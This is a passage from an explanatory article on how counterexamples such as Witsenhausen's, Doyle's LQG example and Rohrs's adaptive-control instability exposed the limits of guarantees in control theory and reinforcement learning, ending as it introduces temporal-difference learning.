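# How counterexamples have reshaped the theory behind reinforcement learning safety

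## What a guarantee in reinforcement learning says, and what a counterexample can do to it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it to train programs that control robots and play games, and AI companies use it to train language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Much of its mathematics comes from control theory, the older study of how to regulate physical systems such as aircraft and chemical plants.

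Reinforcement learning and safety research both rely on guarantees. A guarantee is a proved statement that an algorithm or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has some property whenever certain listed assumptions hold. A counterexample is a specific case that meets a claim's stated conditions but violates its conclusion. A single counterexample, even a very small one, is enough to refute the claim. Counterexamples are particularly important to safety researchers, who tend to rely on guarantees for what they cannot test, such as how a system will behave in situations that never came up in training. If the guarantee is false or does not apply, their argument may have little other support.

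### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory concerns one model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses an example with two states, here called Start and Goal, and two actions, A and B. Once the process reaches Goal, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 at every step. From Start, action A reaches Goal with probability *p*, with no reward for the move, while action B reaches Goal with probability 1 − *p* and gives a reward of 1 on arrival. If either action fails to reach Goal, the process stays in Start and receives no reward. Suppose *p* is 3/4.

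The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1/2, being in Goal is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far to choose an action. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time step, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. A policy is deterministic if it never randomises. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state under that policy.

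For the policy "always A", the value *v* of Start must equal half the expected value of the next state:

*v* = 1/2 × (3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × *v*), so *v* = 6/7, or about 0.857.

For "always B" there is also an expected immediate reward of 1/4:

*v* = 1/4 + 1/2 × (1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × *v*), so *v* = 0.8.

B pays more straight away, but A is slightly better overall because it gets to Goal sooner. Both lines are instances of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The version for optimal behaviour puts a maximum over actions in front:

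*v*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of the expected value of [reward + γ × *v*(next state)].

With *v*(Start) = 6/7 and *v*(Goal) = 2, the right-hand side is 6/7 for action A and about 0.821 for action B. The maximum is 6/7, which equals *v*(Start), so the equation holds.

### The stationary-policy theorem

Comparing "always A" with "always B" leaves out many other policies, such as playing B for three steps and then A, switching after every failure, or tossing a coin whose bias depends on the date. The basic theorem of the field makes it unnecessary to check them. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a single stationary deterministic policy that achieves the highest return possible under any policy, including history-dependent ones, from every starting state.

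Grand-Clément's proof is short and shows where each assumption is used. It starts with any guess at the values and replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If two guesses differ by at most *d* in any state, after the replacement they differ by at most γ*d*, since the right-hand side averages the old values and multiplies them by γ. Repeated replacement therefore converges to a single solution. A stationary policy that chooses an action attaining the maximum in each state has that solution as its value function.

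It remains to show that a policy with memory cannot do better than the best memoryless one. In any given state, each action has the same transition probabilities and expected reward, whatever happened before. So the expected reward from the policy's next action, plus the expected discounted optimal value of the next state, cannot exceed the optimal value of the current state. Repeating this argument over *H* steps shows that any advantage must come from later rewards, and that possible advantage shrinks to zero with γ^*H* as *H* grows.

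The assumptions are these:

- There are finitely many states and actions, so the maximum exists and rewards are bounded.
- The process is Markov, and the policy can see the current state.
- One fixed set of transition probabilities applies throughout.
- The discount factor is strictly below 1.
- The only objective is the expected discounted sum of a single reward. There is no separate limit on cost, and no penalty for a wide spread of outcomes.

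Computing the policy by this method also requires knowing the probabilities and storing a separate value for every state. An optimal policy exists without these two conditions, but they matter a lot in practice, since value learning can diverge when a formula with shared parameters replaces the table of values. Dropping the condition on objectives changes what the best policy looks like. If the limit is on the expected cost, discounted in the same way as the reward, a stationary policy is still enough, but it may have to randomise. If every run has to stay within the limit, the best policy may need memory.

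The theorem shows that an agent can act optimally without memory, but only under the conditions listed. The optimal policy need not be unique, and some history-dependent policies are optimal too.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A convergence guarantee is about where an algorithm ends up. For value iteration, which repeats the Bellman replacement, the guarantee is that after *t* rounds the largest error is at most γ^*t* times the initial error. In the example, starting from zero, the estimates for Goal are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and those for Start are 0.25, 0.47 and 0.62. The largest error halves each round, from 2 to 1 to 1/2 to 1/4. But a guarantee about the limit doesn't determine which action looks better early on. Here B looks better in the first two rounds, and A overtakes it only in the third.

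An optimality guarantee concerns how good a policy is. Small errors in value estimates can allow a much larger loss in the policy's performance. If every value estimate is within ε of the truth, the policy that acts on those estimates loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is 2ε when γ is 1/2, but 198ε when γ is 0.99, a more usual choice for long tasks.

Stability is the traditional concern of control theory. A controlled system is stable if it stays near its target and returns there after a disturbance. A system whose distance from its target grows by 10 per cent at every step is unstable. But if the cost is the squared distance, the starting distance is 1 and the discount factor γ is 1/2, the total discounted cost is the sum of the powers of 0.605, or about 2.5. A system can therefore have a low discounted cost while moving ever further from its target, because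 discounting gives little weight to later costs.

The last kind of guarantee is constraint satisfaction, which means that the policy keeps some quantity, such as damage or energy use, within a limit. It matters whether the limit applies to the average over runs or to each run. A policy that causes 10 units of damage in one run out of ten, and none in the others, meets an average limit of 1 but exceeds a per-run limit of 1 in a tenth of its runs.

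### Three ways a guarantee fails

A false theorem is a published result whose conclusion can fail even when its stated assumptions hold. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) recounts that A. L. Crelle's textbook of 1826–27 claimed to prove that the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2 for any polyhedron. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

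An unproved extension is a belief carried over from a true theorem to a wider case that the proof does not cover. If two stationary policies are each optimal from every state, then so is any mixture of them, and one might expect the same of policies that are optimal from one particular starting state; but Grand-Clément has a five-state MDP in which two such policies always reach the good final state and their equal mixture reaches it only half the time. (The two policies take different routes, and each acts badly on the route it never uses.)

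An unmet assumption is a condition of a true theorem that does not hold where someone applies the theorem. Light (2026) points out in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* that courses often prove the theory only for finite or countable state spaces, while standard inventory and pricing models have continuous ones. Inventory management was one of the problems for which researchers first developed MDPs in the 1940s and 1950s.

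The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a theorem is false, it needs a published correction. If only an unproved extension of it fails, the original paper needs no correction, but the folklore around it has to change. If a new setting doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, neither the paper nor the folklore needs correcting. The conclusion may still hold in that setting, but anyone who relies on it there needs another argument.

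A counterexample can also do milder damage by refuting a step in the proof but not the conclusion. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, and calls one that refutes the conclusion a global counterexample. A result with only local counterexamples is unproved but may still be true.

### The minimax inequality

Many safety guarantees concern the worst case, where the order of the choices matters. If *p* in the two-state example is now unknown and an opponent sets it to either 0 or 1, the value of Start is as follows.

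| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice if *p* is known | 2 | 1 | |

If the learner must commit first, each action can end in 0, so the best worst case (the max of the min) is 0. If the learner sees *p* before choosing, it gets 2 or 1, so the opponent does best with *p* = 1 and the worst best case (the min of the max) is 1. The minimax inequality is the general fact that the first number never exceeds the second. It holds because the entry where any row and column cross is at least the row's minimum and at most the column's maximum, so no row minimum exceeds any column maximum.

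For every *p*, some action earns at least 1, but no single action earns at least 1 for every *p*. Swapping the order of "for every *p*" and "some action" turns the true statement into a false one, and this error is hard to spot in a long proof because only the word order changes.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in any finite game of this kind if both sides may choose at random. Here the learner can commit to A with probability 2/3 and to B otherwise, which guarantees an average of 2/3 against either column. The opponent can keep that average from exceeding 2/3 by choosing *p* = 1 with probability 2/3. A learner that chooses at random again at every step in Start does better, because one unlucky draw no longer traps it there. Grand-Clément finds that the best probability of A is then √3 − 1, about 0.73, which guarantees roughly 0.85. Whether the gap closes always depends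 on conditions, though, and in some games with infinitely many options no amount of randomising closes it.

### What theorists do with a counterexample

Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics, wrote about what happens after someone finds a counterexample. His *Proofs and Refutations*, published as a series of articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976, is a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. The teacher presents Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1811 proof of the polyhedron formula, which involves removing one face, stretching the rest flat as if it were rubber, cutting the flat network into triangles, and removing the triangles one by one while keeping count. A pupil then offers the hollow cube as a counterexample, because it cannot be stretched flat in this way.

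One pupil wants to give up the claim altogether, which Lakatos calls surrender. Another calls the hollow cube a "monster" rather than a polyhedron and wants a better definition that excludes it. More counterexamples and more definitions follow, until an exasperated classmate proposes to define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. The theorem would then be true by definition and have no content. A convergence theorem would be just as empty if its assumptions excluded every problem on which the algorithm diverges.

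A more candid way to exclude cases is to admit that they are exceptions and restrict the claim to a safer class, such as convex polyhedra. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) distinguishes this method, exception-barring, from monster-barring, in which mathematicians deny that the case is a real counterexample. The restriction can exclude too much, since the formula also holds for many polyhedra that are not convex. Mathematicians can also make it without examining the proof, in which case they don't learn what went wrong.

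The teacher prefers to find the step that failed and write its hidden assumption into the theorem as a condition. The formula then covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after a face is removed. This method, called lemma-incorporation, does not always work the first time. A small cube sitting on top of a larger one meets the new condition, yet it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The theorem needs a further condition because a single diagonal cut does not divide the ring-shaped face around the small cube in two. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) lists six methods, but the main ones are surrender, exclusion and the added assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), something close to the refuted thesis often survives in improved form.

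Scholars disagree about how far the account applies to modern mathematics. Lakatos wrote in his doctoral thesis that it does not apply to all of mathematics. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* defends its relevance even to highly formalised fields, and at least one case in the theory of MDPs fits it well. Light describes a problem in which states and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 on a certain set of state–action pairs and 0 elsewhere. That set is regular enough for ordinary probability theory (technically, it is a Borel set), but the set of states from which some action earns the reward is not. After a single Bellman replacement, the values are no longer in the class of functions that the proof started with, so the argument cannot continue.

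Light repairs the theorem by explicitly stating two conditions that the proof needs. First, the Bellman replacement must keep the values within a suitable class of functions. Second, for any positive tolerance, some rule in the permitted class must pick an action within that tolerance of the best in every state. Under these conditions a slightly weaker theorem holds, which guarantees a stationary policy as close to optimal as one likes, but not always an optimal one. Both conditions hold automatically when there are finitely many states and rewards are bounded, so the finite theorem does not need to include them.

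## Optimal and adaptive controllers that turned out fragile, 1968 to 1985

The stationary-policy theorem assumes that the current state is available to the policy. Control theory has a similar theorem for systems with continuous states, such as position and speed, and other theorems about when a controlled system stays stable. Between 1968 and 1985, three small examples showed that engineers had been relying on some of these theorems in cases the proofs did not cover.

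### Witsenhausen's two-step problem

In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the state changes linearly, the cost is a sum of squares, and the noise follows a normal distribution. If a single controller makes all the decisions and keeps a record of everything it has observed, some linear rule, possibly with an added constant, is optimal. The designer therefore only has to find the right weights for the observations and can ignore more complicated rules.

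Some theorists conjectured that nonlinear control rules never help in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems. In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, Witsenhausen (1968) pointed out that the existing proof assumed a single controller with perfect memory, and he gave an example without such a controller in which the conjecture fails.

The example has two controllers, each of which acts once:

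- The starting state *x*₀ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- The first controller sees *x*₀ exactly and adds *u*₁ to it, at a cost of *k*²*u*₁². The new state is *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁.
- The second controller sees only *x*₁ plus noise of standard deviation 1. It subtracts *u*₂ at no cost.
- Whatever remains, *x*₂ = *x*₁ − *u*₂, costs *x*₂².

The aim is to choose both rules in advance to minimize the expected total cost. Only the first controller's actions add to the cost, but it has full information, while the second observes the state poorly. If the second controller also observed *x*₀, the first could do nothing and the second could subtract *x*₀, which would bring the cost to zero. That solution is linear, as the theorem requires.

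Most later work uses *k* = 0.2 and σ = 5. With these values, if the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate a number with variance 25 through noise with variance 1. The mean squared error of its best estimate is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first controller cancels the state completely, the average penalty on its action is 0.04 × 25 = 1, and the second has no error left to correct. The best linear rule is hardly better than either. Under that rule, the first controller multiplies the state by about 0.958, which adds an average penalty of 0.002 and leaves an error of 0.958, for a total of 0.96.

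In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. A starting state of 7, for instance, needs a push of −2, at a cost of 0.16. The average cost of these pushes is 2(1 − √(2/π)), or about 0.4042. The second controller can then distinguish +5 from −5 almost perfectly through noise of standard deviation 1, so its error adds only about 0.00002. The total is less than half the cost of the best linear rule.

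| Rule for the first controller | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.960 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.404 |
| Move to +3.99 or −3.99 | below 0.37 |
| Best rule found so far | about 0.167 |

The two-point rule works because the first controller's action both changes the state and makes it easier for the second controller to estimate. A linear rule can only stretch or shrink the range of possible states, so unless it shrinks the state nearly to zero, which adds almost 1 to the objective being minimized, the second controller's error stays about as large as the noise.

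Witsenhausen proved that if either controller uses a linear rule, the other's best response is also linear. An engineer who started with a linear design and improved the two rules in turn would therefore settle on a linear pair. Neither rule in that pair can be improved while the other is fixed, even though the pair is far from the best one.

Witsenhausen also proved that an optimal pair of rules exists, but he did not find it. Later researchers lowered the cost by using more than two levels and by giving each level a slight slope. The search is hard because the cost has many local minima. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems* (Tseng, 2019) generalised the algorithm that had given the best-known results, with an implementation that ran about 30 times faster. Such searches find good rules but do not prove them optimal.

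### How far the counterexample reaches

Linear rules can still do well in this example. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, derived equations that the two optimal rules must satisfy and solved them numerically. The solutions were linear for some values of *k* and σ, but nonlinear rules did better for others.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found exactly when a pair of linear rules is optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, a linear pair is optimal for every positive *k*. For larger σ, a linear pair is optimal if and only if *k* is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. Their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98 at σ = 5. The penalty for a push is proportional to *k*², so it would have to be nearly 100 times as large as in the standard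 example before a linear pair became optimal.

Lu and Li proved that below the threshold, no finite formula built piecewise from polynomials and exponentials can describe the first controller's optimal rule exactly, although simple formulas may perform almost as well. Their numerical searches at 192 pairs of values found a better rule than the best linear one at 39 of the 106 pairs below the threshold and at none of the 86 above it. A better rule also exists at the other 67 pairs below the threshold, but the searches missed it, possibly because the gain comes only from rare, extreme starting states. A search that finds no improvement is therefore weak evidence that a linear rule is optimal.

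Lu and Li cite a 1999 result by Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai, who showed that for suitable sequences of *k* and σ, the ratio of the best linear rule's loss to that of a rule with discrete levels grows without limit.

Whether linear rules are optimal also depends on the objective. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, kept the same two controllers and the same information but replaced the expected cost with a worst-case measure, the largest ratio of output to input over all disturbances. Linear rules are optimal under that measure.

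This is a clear case of extending a result without proof, from one controller with perfect memory to two controllers with different information. Witsenhausen expected the difference to matter in practice wherever controllers have limited memory or are far apart, and gave space missions, air traffic and high-speed ground transport as examples. He added that every communication problem is of this kind, because the sender and receiver never have the same data.

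### Doyle's example and the missing margins

The next counterexample involves only one controller, which has perfect memory. Its linear rule is optimal for a model of the system, but the real system always differs a little from the model.

Engineers use stability margins to measure how well a controller tolerates such differences. Suppose the plant (the system under control) responds *m* times as strongly to each command as the model predicts. The gain margin is the range of *m* over which the controlled system stays stable. The phase margin is how much extra lag, measured as an angle, the system can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

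A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) measures every state variable and feeds back the optimal weighted sum. A theorem guarantees that an LQR with a single control input stays stable if the plant responds at least half as strongly as predicted, with no upper limit. It also tolerates up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag. In 1977 Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended the guarantee to systems with several inputs.

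In most applications, though, engineers can't measure every state variable. An LQG controller therefore adds a Kalman filter, which uses the model to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and applies the LQR weights to the estimates. This combination gives the lowest expected cost if the model is right. But the proof of the LQR margins doesn't cover it, because the filter predicts the effect of each command as if *m* were exactly 1. Engineers had no guarantee that any of the margin would remain.

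In 1978 John Doyle, in work for the company Honeywell, published a note of less than two pages which showed that there is no guaranteed margin at all. His plant has two state variables and one control input *u*:

- *x*₁ changes at the rate *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*.
- *x*₂ changes at the rate *x*₂ + *mu* + *w*.
- The only measurement is *x*₁ plus noise of intensity 1.

Here *w* is random noise of intensity σ (not the σ of Witsenhausen's problem), and the cost to minimise is the long-run average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*². The optimal controller estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ and sets *u* to −*f* times the sum of the estimates, where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). Its filter corrects each estimate by *d* times the difference between the measured and predicted values of *x*₁, where *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ).

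The controlled system can be stable only if both of these expressions are positive:

*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df*

1 + (1 − *m*)*df*

If *q* and σ are both 60, then *f* and *d* are both 2 + √64 = 10. The first expression becomes 16 + 200(*m* − 1), which is positive only if *m* is above 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − *m*), which is positive only if *m* is below 1.01. So if the plant responds more than 1 per cent more strongly than the model predicts, the system is unstable. At *m* = 1.02, for example, the second expression is −1, and a disturbance grows exponentially instead of dying out. (Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A full stability test moves the lower limit from 0.92 to about 0.93 and leaves the upper one where it is.)

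The upper margin is always 1/(*df*), so it shrinks towards zero as *q* or σ grows. With both at 10,000 it is about 0.01 per cent. It always stays below 1/16, or 6.25 per cent, because *f* and *d* are always above 4. Increasing *q* or σ was also an informal remedy for a sensitive design. Doyle noted that engineers often regarded such adjustments as improvements, but in this example they reduce the margin.

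This too extends a result about the margins of LQR to those of LQG without proof. Doyle advised LQG designers to test the margins of each design, as their predecessors had always done.

### Skogestad's reply

Engineers kept using LQG ideas after the counterexample. Model predictive control, which repeatedly computes an optimal plan and carries out its first step, has spread through industry and often combines a planner with a state estimator. In 2025 the control engineer Sigurd Skogestad wrote an open letter to Doyle asking why the robustness problem had seemingly disappeared. He suspected that poor margins might be rare as long as engineers choose reasonable weights.

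Skogestad found it unusual that the same noise *w* enters both state variables in the example. He tried a more ordinary noise model, in which *w* enters only *x*₂, at the same point as the control input. He set *q* = 1 throughout and computed the range of *m* over which each design stays stable.

| Design | Lowest stable *m* | Highest stable *m* |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, all states measured | 0.47 | no limit |
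| LQG, Doyle's noise model, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| LQG, Doyle's noise model, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 |
| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 |
| PID controller | 0.33 | no limit |

With the ordinary noise model, the margins approach those of LQR as σ grows, but at σ = 1 they are about as poor as in Doyle's version. The designer therefore needs both this noise model and a filter designed for noise enormously stronger than the actual noise. Such a filter no longer gives the best estimates for the actual noise, so the design trades some optimality for robustness. Doyle had suggested something similar at the end of his 1978 note.

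The last row shows a PID controller, the simple type that most of industry uses. It sets its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Skogestad tuned it with his standard rules and was surprised at how well it did, although it tolerates less than a third of the delay that the LQR does.

His results suggest that a careful designer can usually avoid the problem, but they do not restore a guarantee. Skogestad himself cites the counterexample to reviewers who object that his control schemes lack a stability proof and recommend model predictive control because it has one. He replies that most of those proofs assume perfect measurements of every state. That assumption fails when the controller has to estimate the state, and Doyle's example shows that this can matter a great deal.

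### From guaranteed margins to robust control

According to Doyle's *Robust and optimal control* (1996), LQG had relatively little effect on practical design in the 1970s, and critics complained that it ignored things classical engineers already understood, such as gain and phase margins. Its defenders cited the regulator's guaranteed margins as a sign of built-in robustness. Doyle concluded that these guarantees had no practical value and that "the whole notion of guaranteed margins is a bit silly".

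Robust control theory replaced them and included the model's errors in the problem from the start. The designer specifies a set of plants around the model and looks for a controller that keeps every plant in the set stable. This is an example of what Lakatos called lemma-incorporation, because the hidden assumption that the plant equals the model becomes an explicit condition on how far the two may differ.

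The main tool is the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which a system can amplify the energy of any input signal. The reasoning goes back to small-gain theorems from the 1960s. An error in the model produces a signal that travels around the loop. If the error's gain times the gain of the rest of the loop is below 1, the signal dies away and the system is stable. In Doyle's example with *q* = σ = 60, the gain of the rest of the loop is 100, so any gain error below 1/100 is safe, which is the same 1 per cent limit as before.

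Small-gain theorems gave only a sufficient condition for stability, which could be far too cautious. According to Doyle, the robust control theorists showed that the condition is also necessary for a suitable set of errors, so if it fails, at least one plant in the set is unstable. A designer then knows how much of the caution is needed.

Turning this into a design method took most of the 1980s. George Zames proposed H-infinity methods at the start of the decade, largely to emphasize uncertainty about the plant. The first general solution, in 1984, required heavy computation and produced complicated controllers. By the end of the decade, Doyle, Keith Glover and others had much simpler formulas that closely resembled those of LQG.

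Doyle acknowledged that the approach assumes noise is always concentrated at the most damaging frequency, whereas real noise usually spreads over many. He thought this assumption would be misguided if it did not let engineers handle noise and model error with the same mathematics. Much of the work up to 1996 went into combining worst-case model errors with ordinary random noise. Robust MDPs later applied the worst-case idea to uncertain transition probabilities.

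### The stability proofs for adaptive control

A robust controller is fixed in advance and has to work on a whole set of plants. An adaptive controller instead adjusts itself to the plant while it runs, which makes adaptive control closely related to reinforcement learning.

In the common version, model-reference adaptive control, the designer chooses a reference model that responds to commands in the desired way. In the simplest case the controller has two adjustable gains and computes its output as

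*u* = *k*ᵣ × command + *k*ᵧ × plant output.

The error is the difference between the plant's output and the reference model's. Each gain changes continuously in the direction that should reduce the error, at a rate proportional to the product of the error and the signal that the gain multiplies.

Towards the end of the 1970s, several groups proved that algorithms of this kind are globally stable, meaning that from any starting point the error goes to zero and all signals stay bounded. This was a major advance because a controller that changes its own gains is nonlinear even if the plant is linear, so the usual methods for checking stability do not apply. The field also had reason to worry about stability, since instability in an adaptive controller had contributed to the crash of one of NASA's X-15 hypersonic aircraft in the 1960s, as Nguyen recalls in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain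 Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*.

The proofs needed assumptions about the plant, which Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined critically:

- The designer knows an upper limit on the plant's order, which is roughly the number of separate internal motions that affect the output.
- The designer knows the plant's relative degree, which determines how sharply its response falls off at high frequencies. This lets the designer arrange that a certain part of the loop never lags by more than 90 degrees at any frequency.
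- No outside disturbance affects the output.

Rohrs and colleagues argued that no physical plant meets these conditions. Real systems have small delays and fast internal motions, such as vibrations, that the model leaves out, and there is always some disturbance, even if only hum from the mains supply.

### The plant that broke them

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the fuller version of the work, uses a deliberately mild example. The designer believes that the plant is 2/(*s* + 1) in control theory notation, meaning that its output settles at twice the input with a time constant of one second. The true plant has an additional factor of 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229), a fast, heavily damped motion that dies away about 15 times as quickly as the main one and is therefore easy to miss in ordinary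 use.

With fixed gains, the true plant would be stable for any *k*ᵧ between about −17 and 0.5. The simulations started at *k*ᵣ = 1.14 and *k*ᵧ = −0.65, which is well inside that range. Rohrs and colleagues then let the controller adapt under various commands and disturbances.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
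| 0.3 + 2 sin 8*t* | none | stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | constant 3 | unstable within 1,120 seconds |

One of the two mechanisms depends on frequency. At 16.1 radians per second, the true plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error. The adaptation keeps increasing the amplification at this frequency until the loop becomes unstable. The problem does not arise in the proofs because they assume a plant without the extra factor, which never delays a sine wave by more than a quarter of a cycle.

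The other mechanism works at any frequency. If the error and the plant output both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product does not average to zero. If both waves have amplitude 0.1 and rise and fall together, the product averages 0.005, so with an adaptation rate of 1 the gain moves by 0.005 every second, or 18 in an hour. That is more than enough to take *k*ᵧ from its starting value to below −17. Rohrs and colleagues say that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain, since a bounded error can produce an unbounded change in the controller.

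A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long. In the fourth run, the output appeared to have settled into a small, steady oscillation while the gains kept drifting. Anyone watching only the output would have thought the controller was working until shortly before it failed.

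In Rohrs's example, the plant has a higher order than the designer assumed, and the disturbances violate another assumption. The example shows that small violations of the kind found in every real system are enough to reverse the conclusion.

### The dispute

In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of the adaptive control algorithms they had considered could be used with confidence in a practical design, because instability would set in with high probability. In 1985 they limited this conclusion to algorithms "as they appear in the literature" and acknowledged that practical systems might differ from the theoretical ones. They still recommended using adaptive control only where a known stable backup controller or some other safety net was available.

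By then the example had caused years of argument at conferences. The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish pioneer of adaptive control, directly after the 1985 paper. Åström accepted the simulations but thought the infinite-gain argument left out part of the explanation. He thought the main problem was that the controller was estimating two numbers from data that could determine only one.

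In the example, a constant command brings the plant to the right output whenever *k*ᵣ + *k*ᵧ = 0.5, so the pairs (1.5, −1) and (16.5, −16) both work. Because the steady output is the same everywhere on this line, a small disturbance can push the gains along it until they leave the stable range. A sinusoidal command provides enough information to determine both gains. Åström argued that unmodelled dynamics then cause no difficulty, as long as the command is slow enough and strong enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise.

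For cases where engineers can't choose the command, Åström recommended monitoring whether the data are informative, and either adding small test signals or switching off the adaptation when they are not. He summarized this as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data", and noted that several practical adaptive systems already had such safeguards.

The inputs that destabilised Rohrs and colleagues' system were already rich enough, by the usual measure, to determine the gains. To help, inputs must be rich at low frequencies, and strongly enough to overcome the drift. Even then, the system may tolerate only very small errors and disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues warned against treating rich inputs as a complete solution.

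In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) reviewed Rohrs's counterexample as one of several unexpected instabilities that theorists could explain and remedy. Anderson thought practitioners had been right to distrust adaptive control, but described the counterexample as one that "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms".

Anderson's reading seems fair to the 1982 version and a little harsh on the 1985 one. The example shows that the published proofs gave no assurance about real plants, but not that every adaptive controller will fail. Drawing that general conclusion from a counterexample would also have been an unproved extension.

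### What robust adaptive control changed

The response was to change the algorithms and to prove something weaker about them. Nguyen describes two common themes in the new methods: they limit how far the gains can move, and they add damping to the adaptation. The best-known techniques are these:

- A dead zone stops the adaptation when the error is so small that it could be due to noise.
- Projection keeps the gains inside a range that the designer sets in advance.
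- The sigma modification adds a leak that constantly pulls each gain back towards a chosen value, usually zero.
- The e modification makes the strength of the leak depend on the size of the error.

The leak is the simplest illustration of how these methods work. If a disturbance pushes a gain upwards at a steady rate *c*, the gain grows as *ct* without limit under the original algorithm. With a leak that removes a fraction λ of the gain per second, the gain levels off at *c*/λ. For the drift of 0.005 per second in the earlier calculation, a leak of 1 per cent per second would limit the change to 0.5, compared with 18 after an hour without the leak.

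But the leak also acts when there is no disturbance, and it then pulls the gains away from their correct values. Robust adaptive control generally involves this kind of trade-off. The original theorems guaranteed that the error would go to zero under ideal conditions. The modified algorithms guarantee only that the error and the gains stay within bounds, but they do so under more realistic conditions.

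Nguyen's own method, the optimal control modification, makes an adaptive controller more tolerant of delay but can make it track the reference model much less accurately. In one simulated example, a delay of 0.002 seconds was enough to make the standard adaptive controller unstable. The modified controller could tolerate a delay of up to about 0.28 seconds, but its output settled at 1.5 when the reference model's output was 1. A weaker modification would reduce both this error and the tolerance of delay.

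Nguyen also applied the method to Rohrs's plant and computed how strong the modification has to be to stabilise it. The sigma and e modifications can stabilise the plant too, but the designer has to choose their strength by trial and error. If the uncertainty could destabilise the plant, however, the strength permitted by Nguyen's method depends on a limit to the size of that uncertainty, which the designer has to know beforehand. Nguyen concludes that the robust methods have greatly reduced the problems of drift, delay and unmodelled dynamics, but have not eliminated them where the nature of the uncertainty is not fully known.

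## Why temporal-difference learning can diverge, 1988 to 1997

The adaptive controller in Rohrs's example adjusts two gains while it runs, whereas a reinforcement learning program may adjust thousands or millions of numbers, which often determine its estimate of the value function. By 1994 several researchers had proved that the standard learning methods find the correct values if the program stores a separate estimate for every state. Most practical problems have too many states for that, so programmers applied the same methods to formulas in which states share parameters. The proofs did not cover this case, and small counterexamples soon showed that the estimates could grow without limit, even when every reward is zero.

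### The temporal-difference update

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, needs only experience. After a move from state *s* to state *s′* with reward *r*, the program changes its estimate *V*(*s*) as follows:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + α × [*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)]

The step size α is a small positive number. The expression in brackets, the TD error, is the difference between the target, *r* + γ*V*(*s′*), and the old estimate. The target itself contains an estimate, *V*(*s′*), and researchers call this bootstrapping.

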